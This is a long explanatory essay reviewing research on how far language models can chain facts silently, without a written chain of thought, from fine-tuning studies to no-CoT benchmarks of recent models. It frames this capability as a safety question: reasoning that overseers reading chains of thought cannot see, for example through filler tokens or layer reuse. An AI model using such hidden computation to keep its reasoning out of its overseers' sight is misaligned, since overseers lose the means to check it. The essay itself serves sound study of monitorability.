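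*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) presents a simpler fix, tested in small artificial settings. It adds training examples that map each bridge to itself, so that a model given "Hay" must answer "Hay". The model then also learns to combine the two facts, which it can otherwise learn using unrelated internal features.

### Practice with the second fact

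Shi's method relies on an entity like Japan, which the model can already use. If both facts are invented, the model may also be unable to look up the second one. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a small model and symbolic facts suggests this, because their model never learned to use a second fact that had appeared in training only on its own.

Their artificial world had 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, and the 273,600 two-hop combinations in the training data used only 95% of these facts. They traced the model's failure on the rest to what its upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers a single question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers can already find the city, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. To check this, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's activity from the fifth layer's with a linear formula.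 This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers have to do a second lookup for those questions. If a fact never appears in a combination, the upper layers aren't trained to look it up.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The model in effect makes two passes through the same layers, so any lookup that works on a word in the first pass is also available for an unstated bridge in the second. This raised accuracy for every kind of combination that the ordinary model had not already mastered:

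| First fact seen in other combinations? | Second fact seen in other combinations? | Ordinary model | Model with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | partly successful | 97% |
| Yes | No | near chance | 97% |
| No | No | near chance | 84% |

The pattern fits the results of Balesni and colleagues surprisingly well. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace both appeared only as single facts, as in the last row, and the models failed. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language also appeared only as a single fact, but ordinary text presumably often refers to a programming language indirectly and then mentions its creator or age. This corresponds to the second row, where the ordinary model partly succeeds. The same explanation covers both experiments, although nobody planned them to match and a large model trained on the web differs from an eight-layer model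 trained on symbols.

It also predicts that models will fail questions that combine a real first fact with an invented second fact, as in the third row. Shi's results seem to contradict this, since ordinary fine-tuning scored between 81% and 89% when the changed fact was the last hop.

But when the taught fact comes last, the right answer is the word that the model has just practised over 40 rounds of training on a single fact. A model could score very well by giving this word whenever a question looked vaguely relevant. There is some evidence that models do this. On the questions where the taught fact came first, between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers were the newly taught word, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Qwen 2.5 also kept only 42% of its correct answers to the same kind of single question about other people. An experimenter can prevent this shortcut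 by putting the taught fact first, or by teaching many facts at once so that no single answer stands out.

### Combinations in the training text

Karmim and colleagues wrote the two-hop sentences about their invented people in several formats to find out what kind of training text leads a model to combine facts. Some sentences named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". Others left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford".

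Training only on sentences that named the bridge left the models' accuracy on two-hop questions at 2%. This makes sense because once the model has read "Delia Crane" in training, it can predict Ashford from her name without using Marcus. Sentences that left out the bridge gave 54% accuracy in ordinary English and 71% in a more compact, database-like format. The best mixture of formats reached 76%.

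The models may have scored 76% with little inference. A sentence saying that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford contains the answer to the two-hop question. The researchers kept some of the questions out of fine-tuning, but the models could have memorised the answers earlier. The best mixture scored 60% when the researchers counted only questions for which the model also knew both single facts. If the two figures cover comparable questions, the model did better when it was missing one of the facts, which suggests memorisation because chaining would produce the opposite result.

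Since no format helped with people who were missing from the two-hop sentences, Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see combined sentences in its original training before it can combine facts silently. This seems right for the small models in the experiment. The researchers also suggest that the sentences must be about the people in the question, which is too strong as a general rule. Llama could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, even though she did not exist during its original training. Success probably depends on whether the model has practised using the *second* fact, which is about Scala rather than her.

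### Facts in the prompt at a larger scale

All these explanations concern how a model stores facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed storage as a factor by putting every fact in the prompt. The study tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. None had yet been trained further for conversation or reasoning.

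The test uses six sentences. Three give the birth years of three people, and the other three each match another person to one of them by birth year, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must complete a sentence with Bob's birth year, so it has to find Ann first and then her year. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

When the prompt stated the year directly, every model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. With the extra hop, nearly all scored within five percentage points of chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter models built as transformers, the standard design for language models, did noticeably better, at about 50%. Correcting for guesses as before gives 0.5 = (1 − c) × 0.667, so chaining succeeded about 25% of the time. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences.

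A model can therefore fail at two hops even when storage plays no part. The skill of chaining seems to develop late in ordinary training, so a model that has barely begun to learn it may look incapable of learning it. The change can be sudden. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer model on chains of facts mixed with distracting statements. The model guessed at random for a long time and then abruptly reached 100% accuracy, so an early test would not have predicted its later success.

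The models in Allen-Zhu's study are also modest by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B has about as many parameters as the largest of them but was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The more recent open models that Detkov and colleagues tested followed two-hop chains in the prompt without error. When such models fail with separately taught facts, the cause is more likely to be how they store the facts than a general inability to follow two-hop chains.

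### Facts that no document states

In all of these tests, some text states each fact outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left the first fact unstated. They fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. No document said that this city was Paris, but the fine-tuned model could name it and answer other questions about it, without a chain of thought and without any of the distances in the prompt.

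The model has to combine distances from separate training examples to identify the city. A city about 340 km from London could be Paris, Brussels or Amsterdam. If it is also about 880 km from Berlin, it must be Paris, because the only other point that fits both distances is in the North Sea. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) calls this process *inductive* out-of-context reasoning, because the model infers a common pattern from many observations in its training data.

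The same approach worked for other hidden facts. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs (such as 1 and 5 or 2 and 8 for the function 3x + 2), could describe the function and calculate inputs from outputs. But Treutlein and colleagues found that these abilities were unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

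A chained question about the unnamed city tests something slightly different from the question about Russ. The model may gradually infer that the city is Paris during fine-tuning. Training on each distance pushes the weights towards treating the code name as the name of a city in the right place, and after enough examples the model may treat it as another name for Paris. Answering which country the city is in would then take only one hop, like the question about the 17th US president. The model would still have inferred something that no text stated, but before anyone asked the question.

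This could also explain why the method works when separately stated facts so often fail to combine. To predict the distance from the code name to Madrid, the model must use the name as an input and look up where the city is. Treating the name as Paris is a good way to predict hundreds of such distances. A fact like "Russ is married to Hay" gives the model no practice using Hay as an input, because the model only has to produce the word "Hay" to complete the sentence.

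A model can still guess the hidden city by luck, even with an invented code name. Paris is an obvious guess, so a right answer about Paris alone is weak evidence. The test needs several hidden cities, including ones that few people would think of, and it should put the same questions to a model that has not seen the distances. A rough idea of the region can also be enough to answer an easy question. For example, knowing only that the city is in northern France is enough to say that its people speak French, but not to name the river that runs through it.

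The other tasks need similar controls. A model that calls every coin biased will label every biased coin correctly, so the experiment must also include fair coins. The test of an inverse should use numbers that never appeared in the training pairs, because a model asked which input gives 8 may answer from memory of seeing 2 and 8 together.

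## Chained questions joined by numbers, and how current models score

Testing a model on facts from its original training avoids the spurious failures that come with fine-tuning, but it is hard to find two such facts that no text has already joined. Linking the facts through a number makes this much easier. One invented example is "Which country's international calling code is the same as the atomic number of palladium?" The answer is Sweden, because palladium is element 46 and Sweden's code is +46. People who write about palladium have no reason to mention telephone codes, so the training text is unlikely to contain the answer. A model relying on association would more likely answer Russia, which mines a large share of the world's palladium.

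The number 46, unlike a country, has no distinctive set of related words that could lead a model to roughly the right answer. For example, 46 is a shoe size and the number of chromosomes in a human cell, but neither suggests Sweden.

Changing the start of the question is also an easy way to test whether the answer depends on the number. If silver, element 47, replaces palladium, the right answer becomes Norway, although the two metals appear in much the same kinds of text. If the question starts from the number of human chromosomes instead, the right answer is still Sweden, although the question no longer involves a metal. A model that gets all three questions right is probably using the number.

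Any fact whose answer is a number can be chained to any question that needs a number. A hundred such facts and ten such questions make 1,000 chained questions, so a program can generate far more of them than people are likely to have discussed online. But the numbers often fall in a narrow range, which makes them easier to guess than names.

### How Greenblatt built the dataset

In January 2026, Greenblatt used number bridges for the dataset in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The program that writes the questions starts with a numerical fact, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. It then uses that number, n, to pick out something else, such as an element, the nth state to join the Union,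 or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 + n.

To add a hop, the program moves from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prizewinner to a date of birth. The number of counties and the day of birth can then be used to look up another fact, which allows questions of up to four hops. In one three-hop question, the model has to find Alexander Pushkin's age at death, then the state that joined the Union in that position, and then that state's flower.

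Most famous people died old, so a model with no information about Tesla could guess an element with an atomic number in the seventies. To limit such guessing, Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same rule to the intermediate results. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should guess fairly well, does very badly on the two-hop questions, which suggests that the precaution worked.

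The program never uses the same type of template twice in a question, which rules out questions like "Which element's atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen?" Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president" that work as names, and years in which several people shared a Nobel Prize.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Missing facts and confusing wording therefore explain almost none of its failures when it answers without a chain of thought. Much older models such as GPT-4 could be missing more of the facts, which may explain more of their failures.

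### Two, three and four hops

The best results for three of the models were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, and GPT-4 did no better than guessing on three-hop ones. If guessing was the only shortcut and worked 5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro must have chained the facts in about 58% of the two-hop questions and 31% of the three-hop ones.

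Models may have shortcuts other than guessing, because some of the questions don't use a number as the bridge. Three of the ten sample two-hop questions in Greenblatt's post already contain the number, such as one about the motto of the 35th state to join the Union. An encyclopedia article about a state usually gives both its motto and its place in the order of admission, so the filter that Yang and colleagues used for SOCRATES would reject this question.

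Even if 30% of the two-hop questions were like this and Gemini 3 Pro answered every one through a shortcut, it would still need to get 43% of the others right to reach 60% overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6). Opus 4's 31% is less secure, because on the same pessimistic assumption the shortcut would account for nearly all of it.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls further at four hops than a steady error rate would predict. A two-hop question requires one handover from fact to fact, and a three-hop question requires two. If each handover succeeded 60% of the time, the model should get 36% of the three-hop questions right, which is close to its actual 34%. It should also get about 22% of the four-hop questions right, but it scored near chance. The model may run out of layers by the fourth hop, although the four-hop questions also rely more on obscure facts, such as the birthdays of Oscar winners.

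Greenblatt listed ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right and ten that it got wrong, and saw no strong pattern. However, eight of the ten it got right involve adding a number to 1900 to find the year of a prize, compared with one of the ten it got wrong. Most of the others it got wrong require finding a state by its place in the order of joining, or an Oscar ceremony by its number. Writers often refer to prizes by year but seldom call a state "the 34th state", so the model may have had much more practice in using a year to look something up. Twenty questions are too few to be sure, but this would fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a model needs practice with the second fact in combination with other facts.

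Scores also depend heavily on which facts the questions use. On a version of the two-hop set with more prominent facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling prizewinners, who are missing from the easier set. Newer versions of a model do not always score higher, either. Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5, which may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much to use.

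### Adding facts and chaining them

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this prediction into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about what models would be able to do by 2026. For the first, a model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. For the second, it had to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube, then name the element whose atomic number is the sum.

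Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the uranium question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the cube question, Gemini was right 80% of the time under the best conditions, and Opus 4.5 was wrong every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction had failed.

Even repeated correct answers to a question that has been on a public website for three years are poor evidence of hidden reasoning on their own, because the training text may contain the answer. Greenblatt therefore generated similar questions about other people and elements. On those that add an atomic number to an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.1%, which memory of Gao's question can't explain.

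A model can look up two facts at the same time and then add them. If it must also turn the total into the name of an element, it has to finish the addition before it can begin the last lookup. On the wider set of additions, which includes other numerical facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When the models also had to name an element, their scores fell to 36% and 7.3%, respectively.

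Both models can easily convert an atomic number to an element's name when that is all the question asks. The two sets differ slightly, because Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the harder one, but that can't plausibly explain such a large drop. The difficulty is in using a result the model has just computed.

Greenblatt had expected models to get about half of the five-number sums right. They did worse, but their answers were often close. With six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, when the typical total was 288. Its answers also tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out a number. Scoring by exact answers doesn't capture this partial success, much as accuracy can miss small improvements in a model's loss.

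### Filler tokens

Gemini 3 Pro scored best when Greenblatt added filler tokens, which are meaningless text, after the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, and it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three.

Counting to 300 adds no information about Tesla, so the benefit must come from extra computation. The model runs every token in the prompt through all of its layers, and at each token it can use what it computed at earlier ones. But a layer can only use the results of lower layers, so filler doesn't let the model carry out a longer series of steps. A chain of thought does, because each word the model writes comes out of the last layer and goes back in at the first. Filler can't carry a result back this way because its text is the same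 whatever the model has worked out.

Filler gives the model more tokens at which to carry out the same steps, so a lookup that fails at one token may succeed at another. Repeating the question several times helps about as much as filler, possibly because when the model processes "the age at which Tesla died" for the second time, the context already includes the later part of the question, which shows that an element will be needed. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require evidence from the model's internal activity.

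A score with filler arguably doesn't measure a truly immediate answer. Greenblatt still considers it more relevant to safety than a score without filler, because a model in ordinary use will usually have plenty of irrelevant tokens in its context. Scores without filler are less likely to mislead in comparisons with other no-CoT tests.

### Removing one hop at a time

In September 2026 a researcher wrote 24 questions by hand and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher instructed the models to give the final answer immediately, without reasoning. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

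The most useful questions form a series. The longest one starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace. The model must identify the city, then the longest river that flows through it, then the national capital farthest downstream on that river. That capital's airport is named after an inventor, and the number of letters in the inventor's surname is the atomic number of the element the model has to name. In each shorter version, the question supplies one more of the intermediate results:

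| Where the question starts | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace, without its name | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| The name of the city | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The name of the river | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The name of the capital | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer, so if Astra were merely biased towards one element, it would score about the same on each. The steady rise in its scores is therefore better evidence of chaining than any single score. Astra's accuracy falls from 62% to 20% when it has to supply Einstein's birthplace itself. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because his birthplace is very well known. The extra lookup probably leaves too little computation for the remaining steps.

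Guessing is a bigger problem here than in Greenblatt's dataset. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a model that understood only the form of the question could pick one of about seven elements and be right about 14% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest version (four correct answers out of twenty) is therefore no evidence that it ever completed all six steps. Its scores of 62% and 70% are well above what guessing would give.

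Astra's scores have wide margins of error because there were so few attempts. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 8% to 42% on the longest version, 48% to 74% with the city, 56% to 81% with the river, and 84% to 100% with the capital. The true scores with the city and the river could easily be equal, but the differences between the longest version and the city, and between the river and the capital, are probably real.

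These intervals only show how much Astra's results might vary if it answered the same question again, not how much they depend on the choice of question, which matters more. Each model gave 540 answers, but to only 24 questions, several of them variants of one another. The researcher's overall impression was that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. That seems a fair reading of the series, but a different set of 24 questions might give different hop counts.

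### Facts in a table and facts in memory

The broadest set of no-CoT scores comes from a suite called Think Fast. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and strategy, which they and their colleagues ran on 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a rerun of 37 of them on Astra. Some of the scores were:

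| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain through a table | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| What a character falsely believes (Sally-Anne) | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |

Astra made no mistakes in the table task, even with ten hops, but it could not handle six steps on the hand-written questions. The two tests measure different things, because the table task puts the facts in the prompt, where a model can find each one by matching words.

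Greenblatt had found the same contrast in an earlier model, Opus 4.5. When he repeated the question and supplied a table for every hop, such as a list of years with the winner of the physics prize in each, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of four-hop questions. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of two-hop questions correctly.

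Astra's perfect score therefore shows that it can silently carry a result through ten steps, but not that it can recall ten facts in a row.

### Hidden reasoning measured in minutes

Ward and colleagues combine the benchmarks into a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. They fit a curve of this form to the results:

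P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + a log t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted to the data. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so a is negative. The horizon is the value of t at which b + a log t is zero and the probability of success is therefore one half.

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. On that trend, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many of the questions, because nobody had timed people on them.

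The rerun suggests that Astra is already past seven minutes, but it is unclear by how much. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success rate drops. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gives 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, and their final range is 8 minutes to an hour.

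A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that Astra might well succeed on some two-to-four-hour tasks, and suggested saying only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That conclusion is better because the one-hour upper limit comes mostly from the imaginary failures.

The horizon is also a poor predictor of performance on chained questions. Astra's horizon on individual benchmarks ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. Someone who knew all the facts could work out the Einstein question in a minute or two, but Astra mostly fails it.

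### Checking that the model wrote nothing

All these scores are valid only if the model wrote no reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its answer, showed it twenty solved examples and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back. But OpenRouter, the service that forwarded the requests to the developer, might have failed to return some of the reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores.

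Gemini's near-chance scores on four-hop questions suggest that it was not secretly writing out its reasoning, because models that reason in writing do almost as well on four-hop questions as on two-hop ones. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning, and removing the limit made no substantial difference.

For Astra, the evidence that it wrote no hidden reasoning is a count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's software returns with each answer. The count was zero for all 540 answers to the hand-written questions and for about 71,000 answers in the rerun's experiments with filler. Outsiders have to trust that the count is complete. But Astra scored only 15% on KenKen and 0% on a short cipher that came with a worked example, and it would probably have done much better on both if it had been writing out its reasoning. Timing the replies would be another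 check, because hidden text takes time to produce.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also weakened by differences in how the two models were tested. The rerun used a new prompt with an instruction to work in "immediate-recall mode", set Astra's reasoning effort to low and took one answer per question. GPT-5.5 had a different prompt, a setting that switched reasoning off, and eight answers per question. Some of the improvement could come from the prompt. The prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 44% to 100%, but running GPT-5.5 again with Astra's prompt would be an easy way to check.

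Scores can be sensitive to details such as filler tokens. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Adding ten lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about scheming by 14 points.

### Leaked questions

Astra could also have seen the test questions in training. Ward and colleagues keep their datasets private for this reason. Greenblatt removed the data files for the addition questions from the public code and asked others not to post them. The hand-written questions were new when Astra answered them, and their author left the answers out of the main post so that later models wouldn't learn them. Astra's success on new questions makes it much less likely that leaked answers explain its results elsewhere.

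A developer could still have trained Astra on thousands of *similar* questions. The model would then have learned to chain facts and would still have to find the intermediate results for a new question, so this would not count as a shortcut here. But its scores would be a poor guide to how it handles tasks that look nothing like the training questions. Only varied test questions can guard against this, and Greenblatt's dataset has just a few kinds of template.

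### An answer in the wrong language

Another way to keep the working hidden is to make the first word of the reply depend on it. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) gave 18 models everyday requests, each with a rule for choosing the language of the reply. For example, the model must reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. It has to make the comparison before it writes anything, and the content of its reply is unrelated to the arithmetic.

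GPT-4.5 chose the right language for about 75% of the 4,000 items, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 22%. But English was always the wrong choice, so a model that switched language every time would have scored 100% without doing any sums. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore tested the models on 800 reversed items in which English was right, and the models averaged 86.5%.

That control is weak by itself, since a model that always replies in English would get every reversed item right. The two scores are more informative together, because they add up to 100% if a model ignores the sum and replies in English a fixed share of the time. If GPT-4.5 scored near the average on the reversed items, its total would be about 161%, which would be strong evidence that it used the sum. On the same assumption, the total for GPT-3.5 Turbo would be only 108%.

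### Does layer reuse explain Astra's jump?

Shortly before Astra's release, news reports attributed its abilities partly to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. A 22-layer model that uses each layer twice performs 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the worry that this is a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses this design.

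Layer reuse could explain better chaining, because a second pass gives a model another chance to look up a fact stored in an early layer. Sharing layers had this effect in the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The number of layers may matter less than which facts the model can reach from them, so reuse could still be important, although some people took his statement as a sign that it matters little. GPT-4 could barely manage two hops, and a second pass through all the stored facts might add several more without exceeding twice GPT-4's depth.

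There are two reasons to doubt that layer reuse explains Astra's gains in silent chaining. First, silent chaining had already improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody has shown that layer reuse caused that improvement. Second, Astra also improved sharply on tasks such as Sally-Anne, where all the information is in the prompt and the order of stored facts doesn't matter. Reuse could help there too by adding more steps, but so could a larger model or better training.

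Sums of several facts could help separate these explanations. If a model is only better at recalling facts, it should improve at both adding and chaining them. If the main benefit of reusing layers is a second chance to look something up, chaining should improve much more than adding. The decisive experiment would be to train two models with the same data and amount of computation, one that reuses its layers and one that doesn't, and give both Greenblatt's questions.

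## Questions that change one fact and ask what follows

A false premise can also stop a model from answering from memory. In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in "if Paris were located in Italy". The right answer is Italy, but many texts place the tower in France, so stored knowledge and association both favour a wrong answer.

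To infer which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model must temporarily accept that premise while keeping its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. It must also recognize that the premise is relevant, even though the question doesn't say where the tower is. This question changes only one fact, whereas other tests change a whole system of rules or make the model infer a hidden condition from an outcome.

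However, the prompt contains the answer. A model that knew nothing about the Eiffel Tower could answer "Italy" by copying the only country named in the question. Copying would also work for "If Lyon were located in Italy, in which country would Lyon's cathedral stand?" and for any other question that asks directly for the changed fact.

### Yen and euros

A better question goes one step past the changed fact: "If Paris were in Japan, what currency would a visitor to the Eiffel Tower pay in?" The answer is the yen, which the prompt doesn't mention. But a model could get from "Japan" to "yen" without considering where the tower is. To catch this, we can replace Paris with Lyon in the question. The Eiffel Tower isn't in Lyon, so the answer is then the euro.

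| How the model treats the premise | Paris moved (right answer: yen) | Lyon moved (right answer: euro) |
|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | euro, wrong | euro, right |
| Always follows it | yen, right | yen, wrong |
| Follows it only when it matters | yen, right | euro, right |

A model should get credit only if it answers both questions correctly. Suppose it follows the premise with probability p, whether or not the premise is relevant, and answers the two questions independently. Its average score is 50% for any p, because it gets the Paris question right with probability p and the Lyon question with probability 1 − p. It gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A model that passes well over a quarter of such pairs must be treating relevant and irrelevant premises differently.

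The new country must use a different currency. Italy wouldn't work here, because it also uses the euro and the answer would stay the same. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), a study of text that makes models accept a false claim in a document, keeps a chained question only if the true fact and the false one lead to different answers and the answer doesn't appear in the document. It also checks that the model can supply the second fact (here, Japan's currency) without help.

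A model might also pass the pair because "Eiffel Tower" is associated much more strongly with "Paris" than with "Lyon". Some landmarks can separate location from association. The Rosetta Stone is named after a town in Egypt but is in the British Museum in London. If Rosetta were in Japan, a visitor to the stone would still pay in pounds, but if London were in Japan, the visitor would pay in yen. A model that relies on how strongly the names are associated would probably swap the two answers.

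Unlike ordinary chained questions, counterfactual questions leave open what else would change. Someone could object that if Paris were in Japan, it would never have had an Eiffel Tower, since a French company built it for a world's fair in 1889. Few people would read the question that way, because it presupposes that the tower exists. But when the premise is vaguer, a thoughtful answer can look like a failure.

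### Four kinds of premise

For their main experiment, Yamin and colleagues asked about causes instead of places. Each question tells the model to assume that one event causes another, then asks whether some event causes some other event. The answer is yes or no, so guessing gives 50%. They used four kinds of premise, and GPT-4o scored roughly as follows:

| Premise | Example | With a chain of thought | After fine-tuning |
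|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | over 95% | nearly 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | 50% | 75% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | 75% | 90% |

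When GPT-4o had to answer with only "yes" or "no", it scored about 85% when the premise agreed with its knowledge and 65% when the premise was irrelevant. GPT-5 in Thinking mode showed the same contrast as GPT-4o with a chain of thought. It scored almost perfectly when the premise agreed with its stored knowledge and close to 50% when the premise contradicted it.

The drop to 50% therefore happened when the models could reason at length before answering. The fine-tuning also used 160 examples with written explanations. So the main result doesn't measure latent reasoning. If a model can't apply a premise even with a chain of thought, its failure to do so without one doesn't show how many steps it can reason through silently.

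The models probably also reasoned better than the score suggests, because some of the questions have no clear answer. A language model generated the chains of events, following instructions such as to name an effect opposite to the one people would expect. In the cactus example, someone who accepts that rain makes deserts expand might say yes, because cacti grow in deserts, or no, because a desert can expand without gaining any cacti (the Sahara has no native ones). Someone who ignores the premise might also say yes, because cacti need some rain. You can't tell from either answer whether the person used the premise.

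The wording of the prompts also makes the results hard to interpret. The direct prompt asks whether, "given this statement", one event "logically" causes the other. Read strictly, this asks whether the conclusion follows from the premise. In the example with the irrelevant premise, nothing about floods follows from the fact that fatty food causes heart attacks, so "no" would be a reasonable answer even from a model that has learned that rain causes floods. This could account for much of the 35% error rate. The chain-of-thought prompt leaves out "given this statement", so the change in wording, as well as the written reasoning, may have contributed to the improvement from 65% to 75%. Fine-tuning may likewise have taught GPT-4o how to interpret the question rather than how to reason from a false premise.

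A test with more reliable labels found a smaller effect. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built CounterLogic, a set of logic problems in which formal rules determine whether a conclusion follows. The set has equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, and of believable and unbelievable conclusions. They tested 11 models on it and five other datasets, using chain of thought throughout. On average, the models got 72% right when the content agreed with what they had learned in training and 58% when it conflicted.

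Negation widened this gap to more than 30 percentage points in two forms of argument, but longer arguments didn't widen it. The average gap fell to 7 points when Joishy and colleagues asked the models whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. This suggests that the models had been confusing the two questions, which an ambiguous prompt would encourage.

However, CounterLogic can't replace the Eiffel Tower question. It supplies every premise the argument needs, so a model only has to set its own knowledge aside, while the Eiffel Tower question requires the model to set aside one fact it knows and use another.

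### Small models that learned to copy

To find out where the difficulty comes from, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts. These models answered over 99% of ordinary two-hop questions correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on two-hop questions with a false premise, divided equally among three types. With real places, the three types would look like this:

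- "If the Eiffel Tower were in Kyoto, which country would it be in?" The premise changes the first hop, and the answer is Japan.
- "If Paris were in Japan, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" The premise changes the second hop, and the answer is again Japan.
- "If Lyon were in Japan, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" The premise is irrelevant, and the answer is France.

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the name that the premise had introduced. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second hop, as in the question about Paris and Italy, but fails on the other two types of question. A model that ignores every premise also gets only one type right, the one with irrelevant premises, so averaging scores over the three types would hide the difference between these opposite mistakes.

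The models never learned to handle irrelevant premises well, although a third of their fine-tuning examples contained them. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the weights, did not help. But a model fine-tuned only on irrelevant premises handled them almost perfectly, so the unfamiliar format was not the obstacle. That model could succeed by ignoring every premise, while the others had to work out which premises mattered.

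Adding counterfactual examples to the original training, for 20% of the links between facts, raised accuracy to nearly 100% even on the type of question that was hardest for the model. The models learned faster if a special marker identified the counterfactual examples. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported the drawback that the models learned ordinary facts more slowly.

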